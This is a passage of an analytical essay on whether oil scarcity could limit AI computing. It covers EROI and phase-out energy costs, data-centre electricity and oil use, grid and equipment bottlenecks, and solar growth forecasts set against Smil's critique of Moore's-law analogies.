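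If each barrel of oil takes more energy to produce, the energy left for other uses falls faster than the number of barrels. *Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* (Delannoy, 2021) combined a consultancy's forecast of oil production with 39 scenarios for EROI at the wellhead. In its projections, the energy needed to produce oil rises from 15.5% of the oil's energy content to 50% by 2050. Gross production for energy use peaks in 2034, but net energy peaks in 2024, give or take six or seven years.

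The 50% figure depends heavily on how the scenarios project past declines into the future. In one of them, the EROI of each unconventional oil falls by 0.25 a year from 2015. Oil sands start at about 5, reach 1 by 2031 and stay there because that is the model's minimum. Companies would then be using a barrel's worth of energy to produce each barrel, which makes little sense unless that energy is much cheaper than oil. Delannoy and colleagues later reported in a joint statement that the EROI of oil sands has been rising since the first mines opened, and that tight oil may have a higher EROI than conventional oil. A gradual decline in oil's net energy is plausible, but there is much less support for losing half of it by 2050.

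### The European phase-out study

The most detailed estimate of the energy needed for a fast transition covers the European Union. *Physically consistent sectoral pathways for phasing out fossil fuels* (Legendre, Delannoy and Brito-Parada, 2026) models an end to all fossil fuel use by 2035, 2050, 2075 or 2100.

The researchers began with a "sector factor", the amount of electricity needed to replace one unit of fossil energy, for each part of the economy. The factor is low for uses where electricity is efficient and high for uses that may need synthetic fuel, such as aviation. From these factors and the phase-out date, they calculated how much extra electricity the EU would need each year. They then worked out the power stations, grid extensions and end-use equipment required, the materials these would take, and the energy needed to extract, process and transport those materials.

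*New model reveals significant energy requirement of rapid fossil fuel phase-out*, an Imperial College article by Li, gives results for the two fastest schedules. With a 2035 phase-out, building the new system takes energy equal to 39% of the EU's current total supply in the peak year and 25% on average. With a 2050 phase-out, the figures are 24% and 19%. The extra fifteen years lower the peak by almost two-fifths but the average by only about a quarter, presumably because the EU needs much of the same equipment either way.

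Road transport accounts for 29% of the energy spent on building the new system, and over 70% of that goes into end-use equipment, mainly vehicle batteries and charging points. This equipment alone takes about a fifth of the total, so smaller cars or more car sharing would noticeably reduce the energy needed. Replacing fossil fuels as raw materials for plastics, fertilisers and lubricants accounts for another 21%.

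The 39% doesn't include the energy the EU would still spend on obtaining fossil fuels until it stopped using them, or the electricity it would lose in storage and by switching off wind and solar farms when they produced too much. But the EU already spends energy on obtaining fossil fuels, and it would spend less during the transition. Legendre and colleagues found that building the new system takes more energy than the EU now spends on obtaining fossil fuels, but only in the more ambitious scenarios.

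Most of the world's solar wafers and batteries come from China, and much of the metal comes from mines outside Europe. Unless that changed, a large part of the energy would be spent abroad, and Europeans would pay for it in the price of imports. The 39% figure measures the size of the job against EU supply, but the cuts in energy use by Europe's homes and factories could be much smaller. If every region tried to move as fast, though, none could rely on energy from elsewhere.

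The researchers told Li that a fast phase-out would mean temporarily using less energy for things like flying, driving and making non-essential goods. But the EU imports more than 90% of its oil and 80% of its gas, and Legendre warned that exporters may have less to sell as their own consumption grows, so waiting also risks shortages. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Reducing demands in hard-to-electrify sectors can reduce pushback risks* stresses that the findings are not an argument for delay. It adds that relying heavily on hydrogen instead of using electricity directly would considerably raise the energy needed.

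A related preprint, *Complete electrification worsens the net energy prospects of a transition*, identifies a further difficulty in a 2050 phase-out. The industries that build the new system, such as steelmaking, are harder to electrify than the economy as a whole. As cars and heating become more efficient, total energy use falls faster than the energy used for building, so building takes a larger share. For example, if electrification cuts the energy used for building from 10 units to 9 and all other uses from 90 to 50, building's share rises from 10% to 15%. People still get the same transport and heating, so a rising share is not in itself a sign of hardship.

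### Does industrial society need a minimum EROI?

Some energy researchers go further and argue that a complex society cannot survive below a certain EROI. They reason that if an energy source needs most of its output to sustain itself, too few people and resources are left for anything else. Charles Hall, the American ecologist who developed the concept, calculated with two colleagues in 2009 that oil needs an EROI of at least 3 at the wellhead to run a lorry, including the energy for refining, roads and the lorry itself. Hall later suggested higher thresholds for other activities, such as about 12 for health care and 14 for the arts.

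The claim is certainly true near an EROI of 1. A society living entirely on fuel with an EROI of 1.4, Murphy's optimistic figure for maize ethanol, would have to produce 3.5 units of energy for every unit left for other uses. At higher values, a fall in EROI matters much less. A society whose EROI dropped from 20 to 10 could keep the same net energy by producing 5.6% more. That would require money and land, but hardly enough to make the society close hospitals.

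Hall's thresholds also depend on how people use energy. The value of 3 is based on a diesel lorry, and an electric lorry travels farther on each unit of energy it receives. A threshold for crude oil at the well therefore can't be applied to electricity from a solar farm. Richer countries tend to have energy supplies with higher EROIs, but they also have better technology and more capital, which could explain both their wealth and their higher EROIs. Hall is one of the 22 researchers who signed the 2023 statement, and its eight points of agreement don't include a minimum EROI.

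The signatories agreed that building renewables quickly would probably lower the whole system's EROI for a time. They see this as a limit on how fast renewables can be built, because a society can divert only so much energy to construction without disrupting everything else. They think the limit tightens the longer countries wait, because fossil fuels take more energy to extract and less time is left to replace them.

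### The energy cost of replacing road fuel

Replacing oil in road transport is still far from reaching the limit. The fast switch replaces 29 mb/d of petrol and diesel in fifteen years, or about 2 mb/d each year. To power the vehicles, solar farms that generate roughly 400 TWh a year must be added every year. At a unit-for-unit payback of 2.5 years, building each year's solar farms takes 1,000 TWh of energy. Once every new car and lorry is electric, making their batteries takes another 1,900 TWh a year, at 300 kWh for each kilowatt-hour of capacity. These figures leave out the rest of the car because making a petrol car takes similar energy.

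The total of 2,900 TWh is about 1.6% of the world's primary energy, and including chargers and stronger grids might raise it to 2%. Once built, each year's new equipment saves around 1,200 TWh of oil a year, so it recovers the energy spent building it in about two and a half years. According to the energy trap formula, a world whose oil supply was already falling would be better off overall after four years.

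The European figure is much higher because the EU would be replacing coal and gas as well as oil, and faster. Fossil fuels provide about 70% of its energy, so ending their use by 2035 means replacing at least 5% of its energy supply a year. The fast switch for road fuel replaces less than 1% of world supply a year. A fast change therefore leaves less net energy for other uses, but it is still possible unless a country tries to replace nearly all its fossil fuels within about a decade.

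Aviation is much closer to the trap. If synthetic jet fuel contains only half the energy of the electricity used to make it, solar farms that generate as much energy in 2.5 years as was used to build them would need five years to produce that much energy as fuel. This excludes the energy needed to build the fuel plants. If airlines waited for oil to run short, then for at least nine years, making their own replacement fuel would have used more energy than it had saved.

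## What limits the energy supply of computing

Computers depend on oil less directly than aircraft do, because they run on electricity, which power stations rarely make from oil. The third premise, that the growth of computing depends on oil or on things that oil's replacement also needs, can therefore be true only if the link is indirect. Miners, builders and shipping lines burn oil to build and supply data centres, but the amount is small. Electricity and electrical equipment are a more serious constraint, mostly because companies can build data centres faster than utilities can connect them.

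### The oil behind a data centre

Nearly every data centre keeps diesel generators in case the grid fails. *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*, a report by the American clean-air group Breathe Project, estimates that generator capacity at US data centres grew from 20 GW in 2018 to 55 GW in 2024. Operators run each generator for 50 to 150 hours a year, mostly in tests. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that a 2.5-megawatt (MW) generator burns about 50,000 litres in 100 hours. At that rate, 55 GW of generators running 100 hours a year would burn 1.1 billion litres, or 19,000 barrels a day. If data centres in the rest of the world burned the same amount, the total would be 0.04% of world oil demand.

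A long blackout would change that, because data centres store enough diesel for up to 96 hours, according to the energy news site Latitude Media, and would then need deliveries. For an upper limit, suppose that every data centre in the world ran on diesel all year. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA's summary of its 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. A 40% efficient generator gets about 680 kWh from a barrel, so the data centres would burn just under 2 mb/d, which is less than 2% of world oil demand.

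Operators also have alternatives to diesel. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that Microsoft ran a data centre for 48 hours on a 1.5 MW hydrogen fuel cell in 2023. Meta has switched the generators at its site in Clonee, Ireland, to a vegetable-oil fuel that works in ordinary diesel engines. Batteries are enough for short interruptions.

Oil-fired power stations generate between 2% and 3% of the world's electricity, so if data centres drew on the average mix, their electricity would add about 0.05 mb/d to oil demand. Natural gas matters far more, providing about 40% of the power for American data centres, according to IEA figures in The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026).

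Statistics don't separate out the oil used to build data centres, so any estimate is rough. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects this to rise by 75% in 2026, which would make it about $700 billion. The world uses around a third of a barrel of oil for every $1,000 of economic output, and at that rate the 2026 investment would account for about 0.6 mb/d. Mines and building sites burn more diesel per dollar than most businesses, which would raise the figure, but a lot of the money is profit on chips, which would lower it. A newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, puts the gross margin of the chip designer Nvidia at 70–75% (*What does the war in Iran mean for AI?*, 2026).

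The fuel for air freight is easier to estimate. If a rack of AI servers draws 130 kW, a data centre with 1 GW of servers needs about 7,700 racks. If each rack weighs 1.5 tonnes, flying them all 11,000 km from Taiwan to the United States would take roughly 200,000 barrels of jet fuel, as much oil as the world uses in three minutes.

Chip factories also need solvents, plastics and light-sensitive coatings that chemical companies make from oil and gas. Chipmakers use tiny amounts of these and could outbid almost anyone for them. But some of these chemicals have only a few suppliers, so a chemical plant shutting for lack of feedstock could hurt chip production more than a high oil price would.

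Even if all these estimates are too low by half, computing uses less than 2% of the world's oil. It could keep growing through a severe shortage if governments and markets let it buy what it needs.

### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) attributes 166 TWh of this to hyperscale sites, the very large ones that companies such as Google and Amazon run. It attributes another 144 TWh to sites that rent space to other companies and 106 TWh to companies' own server rooms.

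Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before and 1.5% of the world's total. Consumption rose by 50% in those built mainly for AI. The IEA now projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its earlier report, *Energy demand from AI*, projected almost the same amount, 945 TWh, even though investment has boomed since then. The IEA explains that equipment shortages have made faster growth less likely in the next few years.

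The projection assumes that growth slows. Going from 485 to 950 TWh in five years requires growth of 14% a year. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their consumption by 2030, which is about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. That may be right, but two trends have opposite effects on consumption. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, while people are using AI for video, long chains of reasoning and work by autonomous agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

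The United States accounts for a large part of the total. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites an IEA estimate that the country's data centres used about 200 TWh in 2024. Breathe Project puts the 2018 figure at 76 TWh. In *The sprint* (2026), the Dutch bank Rabobank expects American data centres to add about 300 TWh by 2030. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence that independent experts write for governments, includes a survey of forecasters. Their median estimate was that AI alone would use 7.4% of the country's electricity by the end of 2030, or roughly 350 TWh.

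Data centres use a lot of electricity for one industry, but much less than replacing oil would require. Electric vehicles need about 200 TWh a year to replace 1 mb/d of road fuel, so all the electricity that data centres use in 2030 could power enough vehicles to replace a little under 5 mb/d. The increase since 2025 could replace just over 2 mb/d. Data centres would add an average of 93 TWh to demand each year, compared with about 400 TWh for the fast switch to electric vehicles.

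Data centres are harder to supply than these totals suggest because each one takes so much power in one place. The largest now draw more power than the city of San Diego.

### Compute, chip efficiency and power

The power that a training run needs depends on how much calculation it involves, how efficient the chips are and how long the run lasts:

P = C / (eT)

P is the average power in watts, C is the number of operations, e is the number of operations the hardware performs per joule, and T is the length of the run in seconds. If engineers double C, they can keep P the same by doubling either the efficiency of the chips or the length of the run.

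For a data centre, compute means operations per second, so T drops out and power is simply compute divided by efficiency. The doubling times are then related by:

1/D_power = 1/D_compute − 1/D_efficiency

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Computing capacity per watt must therefore have doubled about every 23 months (1/7 − 1/10 = 3/70), or improved by 43% a year. This is close to the 40% a year that Epoch AI measures directly for leading AI chips.

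The same equation implies that a site with no way to get more power could still increase its compute by about 40% a year by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Its compute would grow fivefold in five years, compared with nearly four-hundredfold at the recent pace. A hard limit on electricity would therefore greatly slow the growth of computing but not stop it, at least until chips approached the physical limits of efficiency.

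Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimate that the compute used in individual training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Runs have also lengthened by 26–50% a year, which has held down the power they need. Many now last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer for results in such a fast-moving field. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 40% and run length only 15%, the power needed grows 2.8-fold a year (4.5/(1.4 × 1.15)), compared with 2.2-fold historically.

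### Forecasts for 2030 and the sites running now

Epoch AI and EPRI concluded that the largest training run in 2030 will probably draw 4–16 GW, a range that *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopted. The 2025 edition had given 1–5 GW, so the forecast rose about threefold in a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW, assuming that power would keep doubling every year. RAND estimated that a single training run could need up to 8 GW, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

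These forecasts mainly extend past growth. Epoch AI says that it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply so much power, and that the upper end may not be feasible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that a 9 GW machine would need the output of nine nuclear reactors and would face severe problems with permits and equipment.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site running in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 MW to its computers. Colossus 2 was next at 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The table shows how quickly the record would have to double from there to reach different levels by the end of 2030.

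| Largest site at the end of 2030 | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|
| 4 GW | 26 months |
| 8 GW | 17 months |
| 16 GW | 13 months |

All three are slower than the recent doubling time of ten months. But the largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. At that pace, the largest site would reach roughly 9 GW at the end of 2030, in the middle of the forecast range. Companies could still announce a larger site for 2028, though they would need to start soon.

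This comparison has a large margin of error. Epoch AI expects its estimates for individual sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. The estimates exclude cooling, which typically adds 20–40% at peak, and they measure capacity rather than the power a site draws. Most sites also do several jobs at once, so a 1 GW data centre has not necessarily been used for a 1 GW training run.

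A training run can also be split across sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did with Gemini 1.0. In a 2025 report for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Troynikov described how a developer could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. They expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, presumably because it is simpler to keep the chips together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current efforts are probably enough for runs of around 10 GW, and that energy is therefore unlikely to stop the growth of compute this decade. The evidence so far supports that. RAND thought a training run might need 1 GW in one place by 2028, and a site of that size was already operating in 2026.

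Forecasts of total AI power differ more. RAND's trend gave a worldwide total of 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI considered a total of more than 100 GW plausible in 2030, assuming the United States keeps half of the world's AI capacity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026), also from Epoch AI, raised the possible American figure to 100 GW, not far below the average of 120 GW used by all American industry in 2025. The IEA's 950 TWh is equivalent to an average of 108 GW, but it covers all data centres, including those not used for AI.

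At the end of 2025, AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying chip sales by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. To reach RAND's figure of 327 GW by the end of 2030, capacity would have to double every 17 months. The capacity of the largest single site has been doubling faster than that, so RAND's figure is not an absurd extrapolation. But 327 GW in constant use would take nearly 2,900 TWh a year, three times the IEA's projection for all data centres, and delays in supplying power make the lower forecasts more credible.

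### Four causes of delay

A company can build a data centre in 18 to 36 months, according to Song and colleagues, while new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 10 years. The time from planning to connection is about 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in London and Virginia, 2.5 in Dallas and 2 in Mumbai.

*Grid connection* is slow partly because an engineer has to study each request. The grid operator calculates how a new data centre would change the flow of power and whether any line or substation would overheat. It usually assumes that the data centre will draw its maximum when all other demand peaks. If the network can't carry the extra load, the applicant waits for an upgrade. Power stations wait in a similar queue. The magazine Works in Progress reports that their median wait in America rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months more recently.

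Many requests for grid connections are speculative. A first-come, first-served queue encourages developers to apply early, sometimes in several places, for projects they may never build. Britain, Germany and Texas have begun to favour projects that are ready to start. Other grid operators, including those in Denmark and the Netherlands, have paused applications.

Flexible demand could shorten the wait. Song and colleagues cite an American study which found that the existing grid could take another 76 GW if new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at the busiest times. This is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. The 76 GW is more than twice the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy, and a company in the middle of an expensive training run has good reason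 to refuse. But switching off for 22 hours a year seems minor compared with waiting several years.

*Transformers* change the voltage of electricity between the grid and the data centre, so a finished data centre can't draw power without them. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that American buyers used to wait 24 to 30 months for a transformer and now wait four to five years. It adds that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centres planned in the United States for 2026 already face delay or cancellation because of power equipment shortages. Manufacturers have been slow to expand, and the special magnetic steel they need is also scarce.

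*Gas turbines* would let developers avoid the grid by generating their own electricity, but orders rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers have long waiting lists. BloombergNEF has counted 126 GW of planned gas generation at data-centre sites, though Fortune (2026) says developers will probably not build it all. Many plans use simple turbines, which waste more fuel, because the wait for efficient combined-cycle plants is even longer. The IEA finds from satellite images that about a fifth of American projects have started clearing land or building. It expects only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres in 2030. Off-grid sites make the turbine shortage worse because they need 30–70% more generating capacity than they use, to keep running when a turbine fails.

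A company that can get turbines can bring a data centre into operation very quickly. Elon Musk's xAI did so in 122 days with a 140 MW data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

*Permits and local opposition* are partly a response to cases like that one. Residents object to pollution, noise and water use, and worry about their electricity bills. In 2026, a utility authority near Detroit suspended the water supply to one data centre for 12 months. The effect on bills is disputed. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76%, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. But between 2020 and 2025, retail prices in states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often rose less than the national average. Large, steady customers can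 lower everyone's bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't.

### What a year's delay is worth

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of these delays in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. They modelled a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, at each of 4,317 places across the continental United States. Its power could come from the grid, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, or off-grid solar panels and batteries. Each system had to meet the full demand at least 99% of the time.

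The model had two versions of the solar power system. One converts its output to alternating current (AC), which the grid uses. The other keeps it as direct current (DC), which panels and batteries supply and chips use. Avoiding the conversions cut the lifetime cost of electricity by an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kWh.

The grid is generally the cheapest option in the study if the cost of waiting is excluded. Solar power costs more because the panels and batteries must be large enough for the longest cloudy spell. It costs 21 cents per kWh at a site in western Colorado and 61 cents at one in foggy northern California, even though the two sites get almost the same annual sunshine.

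The options also take different amounts of time to build. Newkirk and colleagues allow two years for solar panels and batteries, and two and a half to five years for a grid connection, depending on the state. They report waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines, but their model optimistically assumes three. It also assumes that 30% of the construction work can't start until the turbine arrives. A simple gas plant takes 40 months to build, so 12 months of work follow the three-year wait, for a total of four years.

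They then add to each option the cost of the computing lost during the wait, at $2.40 per GPU per hour, the market rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. For the whole data centre, this comes to $2.1 billion a year. If the data centre draws an average of 100 MW, and solar electricity costs 27 cents per kWh, as it would in west Texas, compared with 6 cents from the grid, solar costs an extra $184 million a year. Opening one year earlier would cover more than 11 years of that extra cost.

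| Option with the lowest cost, including lost computing | Gas plant takes 4 years | Gas plant takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid solar and batteries (DC) | 85% of locations | 55% |
| Off-grid gas | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |

The grid does best where power is cheap and the wait for a connection is short. In east Texas, for example, industrial electricity costs less than 6 cents per kWh and connection takes three years. Gas does badly in the slower case because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too.

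The results depend on the $2.40 figure, which is the full hourly rent on a chip. But a company that expects a delay can postpone buying the chips, so it loses only the profit. If half of the rent covers the chip and its running costs, an hour's delay costs $1.20. Solar and the grid cost the same at a median value of $1.61, so at $1.20 the grid would be cheaper in more than half of locations. However, Newkirk and colleagues argue that $2.40 is a minimum for companies training the most advanced models, because being months ahead of a rival is worth more to them than the rent. That seems right for the leading AI companies, but much less so for an ordinary cloud business.

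The model also assumes that developers can obtain hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and that DC equipment is available at a scale nobody has yet built. Some of the necessary safety equipment isn't on the market. The study also leaves out the cost of new substations and lines, which favours the grid. Companies' plans differ from the model's recommendations. They have proposed well over 100 GW of on-site gas, perhaps because their engineers know how to run gas plants, which need little land.

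The study matters to the argument about oil because it shows how to avoid the queues without using fuel. This approach costs several times as much as cheap grid power, but many AI companies could afford it.

### Competition with electric transport

Data centres and electric vehicles both need transformers, cables, copper, batteries and grid capacity. If supplies of these can't grow fast enough, computing and the replacement of oil could slow each other down. Little research measures this competition directly, but some of the quantities are easy to compare.

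Copper and batteries are unlikely to be a problem. A data centre contains perhaps 30 tonnes of copper per MW, so building 20 GW a year would take about 600,000 tonnes, compared with nearly 8 million tonnes a year for the fast switch to electric vehicles. The IEA expects data centres to contain 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. If these batteries can run for four hours at full power, they will hold at most 100 GWh, about 2% of what the world's battery factories can make in a year.

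Off-grid solar power would need more batteries. A 1 GW data centre that runs on batteries for 16 hours a day needs at least 16 GWh of storage, about as much as 270,000 electric cars contain, plus extra for cloudy weather. Fifty such data centres would need 800 GWh, less than a fifth of what battery factories can make in a year. Even this demand would not delay car production if it were spread over several years.

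Transformers and grid connections, however, are already scarce. Most electric cars can charge at home through an existing connection, but lorry depots often have to queue for a new one. A depot charging fifty lorries at once draws 10 MW and a large data centre draws 1,000 MW, so one data centre can use up the spare capacity that a hundred depots would have needed. This is most likely in places such as northern Virginia, where data centres are concentrated.

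Data-centre companies can also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per GW of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Paying an extra $100 million to get transformers sooner would raise the cost of a 1 GW site by about 0.2%. Few hauliers could pay that much extra. Where the two compete, computing is therefore more likely to delay the replacement of oil than to be delayed by it, which is the opposite of what the third premise suggests.

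Governments can change which users get priority on the grid. Since January 2026 the Netherlands has put housing, hospitals, schools and defence first. A similar rule elsewhere could favour bus and lorry depots. Competition for transformers may also ease with time, because orders from data centres give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. The IEA notes that AI data centres are adopting high-voltage DC equipment that engineers first developed for electric vehicles and renewable power.

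### Chips, money or power

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest limit on American computing. Several researchers at Epoch AI disagree. Ostrovsky's main reason is that energy is cheap compared with chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. At 10 cents per kWh, a 1 GW data centre spends about $0.9 billion a year on electricity. Its computing hardware costs $6 billion a year if it lasts five years. Even at three times the normal price, power would cost the owner less than hardware.

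But paying more doesn't quickly increase the supply of transformers. In the short run, a high bid mostly moves one buyer ahead of another. Nearly half of the capacity planned for 2026 in the United States faces delay or cancellation, and power is clearly slowing some data-centre construction. Still, the IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months.

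Chips are scarce too. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need for fast access to data, to last at least until the end of 2027, and more electricity would not relieve it. Energy does not limit the chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, used about 25 TWh in 2024, and Epoch AI calculates that this cost less than 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI judges that power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production.

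Money has been easier to obtain than large grid connections and permits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of chips. The chip supplier, Broadcom, agreed to cover part of any loss on most of that loan, which lowered the interest rate. Investors lent $4.5 billion of it without such a guarantee, at 8.5% interest. Another $15.2 billion went to companies building five data centres that already had large grid connections and permits.

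That may not last. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest American technology companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. The technology news site The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, at a cost of almost $7 trillion. Over five years that is about $1.4 trillion a year, twice the investment expected in 2026. RAND's 327 GW would cost roughly twice as much.

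Grid equipment and memory chips will most likely limit growth until about 2028, after which money will become the tighter limit if AI revenue disappoints lenders. An oil shortage could matter more at that stage. The Information points out that expensive oil raises inflation, which usually raises interest rates. If a company borrows the full $44 billion for a 1 GW data centre, a rise of two percentage points in its interest rate costs it about $0.9 billion a year, as much as a doubling of its electricity price.

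## Whether faster technology can shorten the change

The fourth premise is that faster technology cannot replace oil soon enough to prevent a shortage. Its best-known opponent is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has argued since at least 2008 that solar power grows the way computing does and will soon meet all the world's energy needs. More recent writers expect AI to speed up the change, first by directing human workers and later by running robots that build more robots.

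### Kurzweil's solar forecast

Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say* (2008) reported Kurzweil's forecast that solar power would meet all energy needs by about 2028. Kurzweil classed solar power as an "information technology", which by his theory improves exponentially. Its use was doubling every two years, and ten doublings in 20 years would multiply it by about 1,000, which he said would be enough. The Earth receives about 10,000 times as much solar energy as people use. A reply on Econlib (2008), an economics website, said the world would be very lucky to average that rate of growth for 20 years.

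The predicted growth rate was nearly right. The world had about 16 GW of solar panels in 2008 (PV Tech, *Could Kurzweil be right about solar, the Google of energy?*) and about 2,974 GW at the end of 2025 (pv magazine, *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges*, 2026). Capacity doubled 7.5 times in those 17 years, or once every 27 months.

The starting point was the bigger mistake. At 13% of full power on average, 16 GW of panels generate 18 TWh a year, or about 0.01% of the world's energy. A thousandfold increase would have raised that share to only about 11%. Kurzweil later made a similar error. Solar Power World (2016) quoted him as saying that solar panels produced 2% of the world's energy and were six doublings from 100%. Ember puts solar output in 2015 at 256 TWh, which was around 1% of the world's electricity but less than 0.2% of its energy.

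With exponential growth, a mistake in the starting share matters much less than a mistake in the growth rate. If solar power really doubled every two years, starting from a tenth of the assumed share would delay the result by less than seven years.

Solar power generated 2,778 TWh, or 10 EJ, in 2025. Evans and Nam (2026) report that world energy supply passed 600 EJ that year, so solar provided about 1.7% of it. The share rises to about 4% if we count solar electricity as the fuel that a power station with 40% efficiency would have burned to generate it. The table shows when solar would meet all energy needs by each measure if total demand stayed the same.

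| Growth of solar power after 2025 | Counted as electricity | Counted as the fuel it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 2037 | 2034 |
| Doubles every three years, as it has recently | 2043 | 2039 |
| 600 GW of new panels every year | never | never |

The last row is close to current forecasts. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to install 547 GW of solar panels in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025 and the first fall in over a decade. The IEA expects 632 GW in 2030. The total in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) averages about 600 GW a year. If panels last 30 years, building 600 GW a year can never bring installed capacity above 18,000 GW, because by then every new panel replaces a worn-out one. That capacity would generate about 20,500 TWh a year, twice what road transport would need but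 far less than the whole energy system would.

China is the main reason for the fall in 2026. A 2025 rule change requires its solar and wind farms to sell their power on the open market, where prices are much lower. BloombergNEF also sees several large markets reaching saturation, where solar farms have to switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, does not expect the slowdown to last, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). It expects installations in 2026 to grow by 11% in the Americas and by 48% in the Middle East and Africa.

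Batteries could help growth resume by letting solar farms sell power after dark. Sánchez Molina (2026) reports in *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* that the batteries installed in 2026 could move 34% of the year's new daily solar output to other hours, up from 14% in 2025.

### Smil on Moore's law

Smil calls the belief that all technology can improve as fast as microchips "Moore's curse". In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*, he compares the doubling of transistor numbers every 18 months or so with progress elsewhere:

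| Technology | Average improvement a year |
|---|---|
| American maize yields since 1950 | 2% |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators, 20th century | 1.5% |
| Efficiency of indoor lighting, 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| Fuel economy of new American cars, 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| Energy needed to make a tonne of steel, 1950–2010 | 1.7% |

Performance that improves by 2% a year takes 35 years to double. Some technologies also stop improving. Intercontinental travel became 25 times faster between 1900 and 1958, but airliners have hardly become faster since.

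Smil first made this argument in a 2008 essay, which Friedemann reprints in *A transition from fossil fuels to renewables could take a century*. He was replying to Al Gore, the former US vice-president, who had called for the United States to produce all its electricity from carbon-free sources within ten years and had cited the falling price of computing as a reason for confidence. Smil calculated that this would require more than 1,000 GW of new capacity, in a country that had been adding less than 30 GW a year, and at least 40,000 miles of new high-voltage lines. He argued that new energy sources spread slowly mainly because they need expensive infrastructure, and that better devices do not speed up its construction. He predicted that no new energy source or engine would take 20–25% of its market in the next decade. The prediction was correct. Solar power supplied only 8.7% of the world's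 electricity even in 2025, and electric cars did not reach a quarter of new-car sales until that year.

The usual reply to Smil is that solar cells and batteries are made on production lines, as chips are. Smil lists solar cells among the products that microchip technology transformed. The cost of adding a gigawatt of solar power fell by an average of 13.5% a year in the decade to 2025, and Ember reports that battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Nevertheless, a writer for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) who had done doctoral research on solar cells rejects the comparison with Moore's law. At 13.5% a year, the cost of solar halves in just under five years, which is much slower than in computing but several times faster than anything in Smil's table.

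They also measure different things. A typical solar panel turned about 15% of sunlight into electricity in 2010 and turns about 22% into electricity now, an improvement of 2.6% a year, well within Smil's range. Solar power grew so fast because factories made far more panels at a far lower price. Smil's argument about infrastructure fits the present slowdown better than his argument about performance, because panels are cheap and plentiful but many grids can't take all their output at midday.

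### Modis on the end of exponential growth

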